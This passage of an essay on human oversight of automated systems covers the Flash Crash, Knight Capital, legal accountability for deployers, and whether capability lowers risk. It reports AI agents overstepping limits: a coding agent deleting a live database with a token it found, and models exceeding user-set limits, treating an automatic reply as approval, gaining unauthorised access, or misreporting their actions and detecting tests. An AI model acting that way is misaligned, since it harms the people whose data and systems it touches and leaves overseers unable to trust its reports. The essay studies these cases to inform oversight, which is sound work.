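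By 2:45 the price was falling very fast. In about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 percent, and orders to buy shrank to $58 million. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the CME exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place (IFM 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

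The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. It sold 35,000 contracts before the crash and about 40,000 after it, while the market was recovering, so the size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation based on that day's trading data, counts only 16 high-frequency traders in the contract and concludes that they did not cause the crash. Chesterman blames a dishonest trader, but economists who later examined the data doubted that the trader had caused it and found the regulators' explanation consistent with the evidence.

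A rule that people at CME had set in advance triggered the trading pause at 2:45:28. Nobody made that decision in the moment, and five seconds would have been too short for anyone to work out what was happening. The crash is therefore good evidence that people can control a fast system through a rule they set beforehand, but not that they could have controlled it by watching. Nobody knows what the price would have done without the pause, though it is very unlikely that the fall was about to end at that second anyway.

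The pause also applied only to futures. Shares in individual companies kept falling, and some traded for a penny while others sold for $100,000. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically, and their staff had to decide whether the prices were real before trading again. Some firms withdrew altogether. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped at once that too few buyers were left. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered. In response, regulators tested circuit breakers that halted trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

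### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no such rule to stop its software on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, gives an unusually complete account of the accident. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter used to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough, and did not retest it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to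 check the work.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders after the customers' original orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had registered that they were complete, but the router didn't receive this information. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

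Senior staff saw positions building up soon after the market opened, so most of the delay came from trying to understand the fault. Knight's monitoring screen relied on people to notice trouble, did not show each account's limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. While doing so, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

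Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system. If staff had disconnected the router after five minutes, even without knowing the cause, the loss at the average rate would have been about $50 million. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders far sooner. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace, the positions passed $2 million in about one second.

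Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build them. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, in the agency's first case under a rule requiring brokers to limit such risks. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the later accident had cost the company.

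### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An AI agent can cause a disaster with one action. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

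When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. This account is plausible, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but as Crane points out, such instructions only advise the model and can't block a command.

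To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a code that a program uses in place of a password. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. He says Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that tokens limited to one project did exist, but he accepts that Railway's design didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than it needed.

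Railway's system then carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent, which chose its own next steps, used a different route that Railway had built for scripts that programmers write for a known purpose. Asking the agent to type the volume's name as confirmation might not have helped, because an agent can do that as easily as a person can. Crane wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message to a human.

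Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The most recent backup he could find was three months old, so he spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their reservations. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage.

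Railway eventually restored all the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. Abdelwahab and Crane both had reasons to defend their own companies, but they agree that one command from an agent could delete a live database immediately. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) notes that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. That seems right as a guide to prevention, since a narrower token would have stopped this deletion even if the agent had made the same mistake.

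Limits on access can fail too, as they did at OpenAI a few weeks later.

### When AI traders react alike

In her speech *Agents of change* (30 June 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If AI agents traded on a large scale and many responded to an event in the same way, they could make prices swing more violently. She asked whether markets need something like a kill switch, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also said that having a person approve every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic".

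A market-wide switch would deal with a problem that no firm can see in its own records, since each firm's agent may be behaving sensibly by itself. But it would also stop investors who have good reason to sell urgently. Breeden raised the idea as something to investigate, and central banks are building a simulation that could help. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), run with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare fund managers that follow fixed rules with managers based on language models. It has not yet published results.

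*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports a simulation of a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could choose whether to withdraw their money early. Withdrawing always paid 1. Staying paid up to 2, depending on how strong the economy was, but it paid less if others withdrew, because the fund had to sell $1.25 of assets to raise each $1. In a moderately strong economy, staying paid 1.2 if nobody else withdrew and about 0.79 if the other 29 did. An investor therefore had to guess what the others would do, as depositors do in a bank run.

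The researchers tested two kinds of AI investor. One learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. The other was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, run as separate copies that each reasoned from a description of the game. When the right choice depended on what the others did, the trial-and-error investors all switched from leaving to staying at the same economic strength. The language models made different choices despite identical instructions, because they made different predictions about one another.

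The researchers then added a chance that the fund would default and pay nothing to those who stayed, without changing the average payoff. The language models behaved much as before. The trial-and-error investors withdrew far too often, even when staying was clearly better on average. After a few bad experiences they seldom stayed again, so they never learned that staying usually paid. Anand and colleagues also gave each investor a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength, which helped the language models settle on a shared rule for when to withdraw.

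An experiment at the US Federal Reserve was more reassuring about language models. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated a study in which 32 finance professionals traded using private clues and a record of other people's trades. Four language models followed their own clues in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They were also less likely to ignore their own clues because of what others had done. But when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few sensible decisions. A quirk like that could mislead many traders at once if they used similar models. The models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

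Copying other traders is only one way for agents to end up acting alike. They can also do so without seeing one another's trades if they have the same information and interpret it similarly, a form of the algorithmic monoculture found in hiring. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They separated each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value from the rest of its behaviour. If that remaining behaviour varies independently between traders, it averages out in a large market. If it is correlated, some of it stays:

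variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of traders, σ² is the variance of one trader's remaining behaviour, and ρ is the average correlation between traders. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and a minimum of 0.010 however many models are used. Ten independent traders would reduce the variance to about 0.002, but ten of these models would reduce it only to about 0.011, and adding thousands more would hardly lower it further.

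They then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, replacing random traders with models kept the price closer to the asset's true value. But when every model also read eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

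This shows that shared false information can turn a stabilising influence into a harmful one, but not that people would do better. The random traders couldn't be misled because they ignored all information, but human investors might have believed the comments too. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would follow bad advice. None of these simulations tested the effect of trading faster, and a shared mistake could do harm even if each agent waited an hour before acting on it.

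### What each safeguard changes

The usual technical safeguards change different parts of the delay formula.

A rate limit lowers the number of actions an agent can take per second but does not change how long it takes someone to stop it. The agent that made 39,000 changes before anyone stopped it would have made 780 under a limit of one per second. A limit would not have prevented the damage at PocketOS, which took only one action. Rate limits also slow useful work, so they suit jobs such as closing accounts better than buying shares at the current price.

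Circuit breakers shorten all three parts of the delay. They stop the software as soon as a measurement crosses a threshold, and people can look for the cause afterwards. Knight's $2 million limit could have worked this way. It is hard to choose a measurement that changes when the system goes wrong. The cancer patients whom Colorado's software refused were probably too small a share of applicants to set off a limit on total refusals. There must also be a sensible state for the system to stop in. Pausing account closures harms few people, but pausing benefit payments may leave many without money.

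Delaying an action's effect, like the 13-minute hold described earlier, helps only if somebody sees the fault before the action takes effect. It doesn't help anyone notice or understand the fault more quickly. Crane knew about the deletion within 10 minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample.

Narrow permissions work even if nobody notices a problem, because the system can't carry out the forbidden action. They are less useful when the harmful action is part of the job. Knight's router had to send orders, so Knight couldn't have removed that permission without closing the business. It could, however, have capped the total value of the orders.

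Backups shorten the recovery from a fault, though they don't help anyone stop it sooner. A company loses whatever data it has added since its last usable copy, so if it copies its database every midnight and loses the original at three in the afternoon, it loses 15 hours of work. The copy has to be somewhere the command that destroyed the original can't reach, and staff need to have practised restoring it, or they may spend 30 hours finding out whether they can. Breeden suggested going further for banks, asking whether the most important ones should be able to rebuild their core systems from nothing, or have another institution take over their basic functions during a failure.

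### What people can undo

An action is easiest to reverse when it only changes a record, but people act on incorrect records before they are fixed. Restoring PocketOS's data did not undo the disruption to Crane's customers that Saturday, and Omega Young won her Medicaid appeal in Indiana a day after she died.

Undoing a trade also affects whoever was on the other side. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. If a share had been worth $40, a sale at $15 was cancelled and a sale at $17 stood, so someone who sold at $17 lost more than half the earlier value. Investors hadn't known what the cutoff would be. During the crash, some traders hesitated to buy partly because they worried that if they resold the shares, the exchanges might cancel only one of the two trades and leave them with a position they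 didn't want. The possibility of reversal may therefore have made the crash worse. Regulators later introduced clearer rules for cancelling trades.

Some harms can't be reversed. An agent that publishes medical records can delete the page, but it can't recall the copies people have made. Nobody can take back an injected drug or give a patient the treatment she needed last year. Money may compensate people for these harms but doesn't undo them. Backups and appeals are therefore poor protection, and a deployer has to rely on narrow permissions, an enforced delay, or prior review by someone who has time to refuse.

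The same action can also be reversible or irreversible depending on how a system carries it out. A PocketOS employee who tested a deletion on Railway's website would have seen an option to undo it, and could reasonably have assumed that an agent's deletion could be undone too.

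## Are deployers held to account, and could they choose otherwise?

When an AI agent deletes its own company's database, the company bears most of the loss and has good reason to fix the cause. But an insurer or welfare agency usually saves money when its software wrongly rejects a claim. People's choice to deploy these systems is therefore reassuring only if they are held to account for the harm they do to others and could realistically have added human review. Courts have mostly refused to let deployers blame their software, but the rulings often come years after the harm and apply to only one person.

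### Blaming the chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. He did, but the airline refused the claim because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more reliable than another.

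The tribunal only had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It didn't have to decide whether anyone was morally to blame for the chatbot's answer, which is where philosophers find a responsibility gap. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy. Moffatt had a screenshot of the advice and could show what it had cost him, whereas someone refused because of a score may not know that the score exists.

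### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

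The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

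If SCHUFA had been right, the woman could not have got a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision, because the score played a determining role in whether the lender would lend. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the law even if nobody objects.

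Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The outcome would be less clear if lenders rejected, say, 60 percent of applicants with poor scores. The case also involved two separate companies, but it seems reasonable to apply the same reasoning to an agency whose own staff nearly always follow its software. EU regulators have long said that token human involvement doesn't count, although a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that a review is token.

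Wilson and colleagues think the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside Article 22 because a person has some part in the decision. The SCHUFA ruling makes that less certain, at least for scores that other people treat as final.

### The customer who couldn't get a €10 phone contract

The court later considered what a deployer has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". But the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

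In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found that a woman assessed by an automated system had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced that result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might say that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that if a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator can examine those secrets in closed proceedings.

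An explanation of this kind would make an appeal much easier and help a regulator spot a faulty rule that affects many people. But few people would go to as much trouble over a phone contract as this customer did. An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the firm owed her more information, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

### Oversight duties that start in 2027

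The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the system as well as the individual decision. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, price health insurance or determine eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard their outputs and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

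Neither article generally requires a person to review each decision before it takes effect. A deployer might comply by having trained staff monitor software that automatically refuses people, although Article 22 could still prohibit the refusals.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

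| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses such as lending, hiring and benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Private systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

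A bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the oversight duties for as long as it keeps the design largely unchanged, while a bank that starts using the same kind of model a month later could not. This gives the first bank a reason to keep its old model when a better one becomes available.

Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that weren't ready. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that in January the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the postponement. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) also criticises it in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, but thinks that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time. The new dates do not depend on when the standards are finished, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)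 advises companies not to count on another extension.

The amendments also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who used AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

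### From a ban to a permission

Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. At present, a bank whose clerks could easily decide on loans will struggle to show that automatic decisions are necessary for its contracts. Under the proposal, the bank could call them necessary even if a person could make the same decisions.

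An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament agrees on its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

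Britain has already replaced its ban on significant decisions made by software alone. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most such decisions if the organisation informs the person affected, lets them respond, provides human intervention and allows them to contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act does improve on the word "solely" by treating a decision as automated whenever no person is meaningfully involved.

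The British approach of permitting automated decisions with safeguards suits a shop that approves small loans in seconds, and the shop's customers may prefer it. But it makes protection depend more on review after the decision, which the person refused has to start, and most people with a good case never do. A ban with exceptions requires the deployer to find an exception before it refuses anyone.

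### Hearings and doctors in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but its constitution does protect some people from losing benefits without a hearing. New York City used to let welfare recipients object in writing before it cut off their payments, but gave them a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person who loses her welfare may have nothing to live on while she proves the mistake. The city must tell her its reasons and let her speak to an impartial official and question witnesses against her.

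Justice Hugo Black dissented, predicting that if governments could not easily remove people from welfare, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before accepting them. The worry is reasonable, because protecting people who already have a benefit can make everyone else wait longer for it. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court declined to extend the same protection to disability benefits, partly because recipients were less likely to be destitute.

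*Goldberg* requires a human review during which benefits can continue, and many automated systems lack one. California instead stopped payments on 1.1 million unemployment claims pending review. Even where a hearing is available, a recipient generally has to request it, and she can't do that properly if the notice doesn't tell her what went wrong. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), Indiana's highest court held that the state's notices were unconstitutional because they accused applicants of failing to cooperate but didn't say which documents were missing. Omega Young, who lost her Medicaid over the same accusation, died three years before the ruling.

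Software can also make it harder for a court to see how an official reached a decision. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that American officials must use when they first assess a disability claim. The program takes them through a series of screens and generates the official explanation of their decision. If it doesn't allow a line of reasoning, the explanation will omit that reasoning, and a judge will have no sign that the software excluded it.

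Talbert's main example of this is a change that stopped officials from mistakenly deciding claims under a particular rule, so it may well have improved their decisions. In a second, more troubling example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the option to recommend release from the software its officers use to assess detainees, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert argues that agencies should disclose such designs and, when a change would substantially alter outcomes, consider whether the law requires them to consult the public first. Citron objected to Colorado's miscoded benefits rules on similar grounds.

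American states have also begun to require a clinician's judgement when health insurers refuse care. An Arizona law that took effect in 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review individually each refusal on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent judgement and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. A California law, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified professional to make such refusals. Both laws still let insurers approve requests automatically.

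These laws would clearly prohibit the batch signing that former Cigna doctors described, but they don't specify how long a proper review should take. A regulator may also need the insurer's internal records to find out what its doctors do. State insurance laws don't apply to the plans that many large employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work. They generally don't apply to Medicare's private plans either, which federal law mainly governs.

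### Paying for the mistakes that nobody reports

Even a deployer that loses every case against it may come out ahead. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 10,000 claims of $200 each. If 5 percent of the patients appeal and win, the insurer pays out $100,000 and keeps $1.9 million. To remove that gain, a court or regulator would have to add a penalty to each successful appeal:

penalty = value of the claim × (1 − share corrected) / share corrected

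Here the penalty comes to $200 × 0.95 / 0.05, or $3,800 on top of the $200 claim. If half of the patients won on appeal, a penalty of $200 would be enough. A deployer can therefore answer for every mistake that reaches a court and still profit from those that don't, unless someone penalises it for the whole pattern of mistakes.

Group lawsuits and large fines can hold deployers to account. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for breaching the oversight duties, once those duties apply. Compensation is harder to get because victims usually have to prove that the system caused their loss. The EU proposed an AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. Wilson and colleagues report criticism that the proposal left causation too hard to prove. It also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies another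 reason to give a person a nominal role in the process.

Having its own money at risk doesn't guarantee that a deployer will be careful either. Knight Capital stood to bear the whole loss from any fault in its trading software, yet it left out basic safeguards.

### When checks cost customers

A deployer may know that review would prevent harm and still feel that competition leaves no time for it. Trading provides the clearest evidence. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief gaps between the prices of two products that follow the same American share index. A trader can profit from such a gap by buying the cheaper product and selling the more expensive one. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011. Firms spent more and more to compete for these gaps, but the profit from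 a typical one hardly changed.

Nobody could have approved those trades by hand even in 2005, and by then the race for speed also gave brokers a reason to skip automatic checks. Brokers normally compared a customer's orders with preset limits before sending them to an exchange, which took a tiny fraction of a second. To save that time, some offered "naked access", which let customers trade through the broker's connection without the checks. Aite Group, a research firm, estimated in 2009 that naked access accounted for 38 percent of trading in US shares.

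In 2010 the SEC required every broker to apply such controls. This removed an important reason for skipping them, the fear of losing customers to a less careful broker. The rule could not make brokers apply the controls well, as Knight showed two years later.

A rule for everyone can help when competition discourages human review. Suppose two online lenders each earn $10 million a year while their staff check every refusal. If one drops the checks and gives instant answers, it earns $13 million and the other earns $6 million. If both drop them, each spends more on advertising to win back customers and earns $8 million. Each lender earns more without the checks whatever the other does, but a law requiring them would leave both with $10 million instead of $8 million.

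Competition pushes companies to remove human review only if customers value speed more than a careful decision, and some companies find that they don't. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. Customer service is less consequential than refusing a loan, and an unhappy customer can leave, but the case shows that competition can also lead companies to bring back human staff.

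### Budgets and contracts

A welfare agency that drops human review may say that it lacked the staff, but it can't blame the market, because it has no rivals. Suppose an office needs 40 people to check every proposed refusal, and the legislature pays for 25. The director can let the queue grow, let the software refuse people without review, or approve some claims without checking them. Even with a fixed budget, she chooses who bears the consequences of the shortage. If a law also penalises her for overpayments but not for wrongful denials, as the American food-aid rules do, she will be under pressure to shift those consequences onto applicants.

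Part of the responsibility then belongs to the legislators. In Indiana, the governor had decided to replace local caseworkers, and call-centre staff could not bring them back. In cases like this, the person who had a choice was often further from the claimant than the person who refused her claim.

A contractor paid from the savings its refusals produce, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, also has a reason to keep each review short. It could have declined the contract, but another company might have taken it on the same terms. The government could have paid the cost of the reviews instead. The contractor is responsible for how it treats each patient, and the officials who wrote the contract are responsible for rewarding refusals.

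### Putting people back

Governments have restored human decisions when they wanted to. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades for students who could not sit their final school exams because of the pandemic. The model lowered about 39 percent of teachers' proposed grades. Students protested, and four days after they got their results, the government let them keep their teachers' grades unless the model's were higher.

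Michigan took 22 months to stop its computer from making fraud findings by itself, although people there were losing far more money. One likely reason is that the English students all received their results on the same morning and could compare them, while Michigan accused people one at a time. The English decision also caused problems, as grades rose well above those of earlier years and some universities had more qualified applicants than places.

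These reversals show that review was possible, but each followed protests, legal action or complaints about quality, and none happened simply because a deployer changed its mind. Accountability and choice therefore depend on each other. A deployer that expects no consequences will go on considering review too expensive for longer than one facing hundreds of thousands of angry families.

### An explanation or an excuse?

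American courts considered a version of this problem long before AI. In 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The crews would have heard the weather forecast on a working radio, but few tug companies supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the appeals court judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

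Human review of a million decisions, however, costs much more than a radio did. Whether pressure excuses a deployer should depend on what the missing safeguard would have cost and whether the deployer could have declined the task. A trading firm can fairly say that it could not have a person approve each order, but it could have limited its total position or had a second person check new code. Likewise, an agency without enough reviewers could still audit a sample of refusals or keep paying people while it investigated them. Most of the deployers in the worst cases had left out an inexpensive safeguard, so although the pressure they were under explains their choices, it does not excuse them.

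Pressure is a better excuse when a deployer has tried the easier safeguards, told those in charge that these safeguards are inadequate, and has no power to stop the deployment. An official in that position has done about as much as anyone could ask, and blaming her would make her another moral crumple zone. The people who ignored her warning would have a much weaker excuse.

Collective rules can change deployers' choices. Regulators can require the same checks of every competitor, as the SEC did with brokers, and penalise the refusals that nobody appeals. Legislators can fund reviewers when they order an agency to find more fraud, and contracts can pay for accurate decisions instead of refusals. These rules work better against rivalry within a market than between countries, because governments also worry about falling behind. Raposo notes that the EU promoted its amendments to the AI Act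 partly as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness. Until December 2027, a European lender that gives its reviewers the training and authority the act describes will do so at its own expense, while its competitors can wait.

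## Does greater capability lower the risk or raise it?

A deployer who can't afford enough reviewers may hope that a better system will need fewer. A highly capable AI should make fewer mistakes than a fraud score or a fixed rule, handle unusual cases better and ask a person for help when a case is unclear. But organisations also give a better system more decisions and more important ones. Its work is harder to check, and people watch it less closely because it is usually right.

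Both answers fit into one relation:

uncorrected harm = decisions × error rate × harm per error × share left uncorrected

Greater capability lowers the error rate but tends to raise the other three terms. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and gets 2 percent of them wrong, or 20,000. Its successor gets only 0.1 percent wrong, so organisations let it make 50 million decisions a year, and it makes 50,000 errors. If reviewers used to catch half the errors but now catch only a tenth because errors have become rare, the number left uncorrected rises from 10,000 to 45,000.

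This leaves out who made the other 49 million decisions before, if anyone did. If caseworkers made them with a 1 percent error rate, they made 490,000 errors, and handing their work to the new system is a huge improvement. If nobody made those decisions, the system's errors are new, as most of Robodebt's false debts were.

A deployer can count decisions from its own logs. It can measure the error rate only if somebody later finds out the right answer, which seldom happens when an agency refuses a benefit. It mostly has to guess the harm per error, because the same $200 refusal may annoy one patient and leave another without treatment. It also has to guess the share of errors left uncorrected, unless it audits a random sample.

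### Staying within authority

An AI agent can also go wrong by doing something it had no authority to do. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking, and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Inaccurate accounts make human review harder, because reviewers often start from the agent's own summary.

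Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. An agent that pushes through obstacles finishes more tasks, but it may also try to get around a missing permission.

The episode is good evidence that capability doesn't automatically bring restraint. It also shows review before release working, since people tested the system, found the fault and kept it from the public. They had time to do this because a product launch can be delayed.

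An agent that requests permission is safer only if somebody is there to answer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier release, exceeded its authority more often than two older models, but it also often requested permission first, which they never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

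Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave more encouraging results. According to thezvi's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model made up facts less than a third as often as an earlier version and was less likely to continue with tasks it could not do. It also detected much more often that it was being tested. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, which would make good test results weaker evidence about ordinary use, though thezvi finds evidence both for and against a large effect.

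Serious breaches seem to occur in only a small share of runs. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 evaluation records for its models and found four incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. At that rate, 50 million runs would produce about 1,400 incidents. Ordinary office work should produce far fewer, because these were cybersecurity tests and a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet. Even so, a deployer with enough agents can't rely on a low rate alone to avoid serious breaches.

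Agents also break rules that are much more mundane. Narayanan and Kapoor's group gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents ignored explicit instructions on how long to explore, how often to get a review from an AI tool and how long the paper could be. The tool identified many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, but exceeding a length limit gives no reason to suspect an agent of plotting.

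### How much people still check

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

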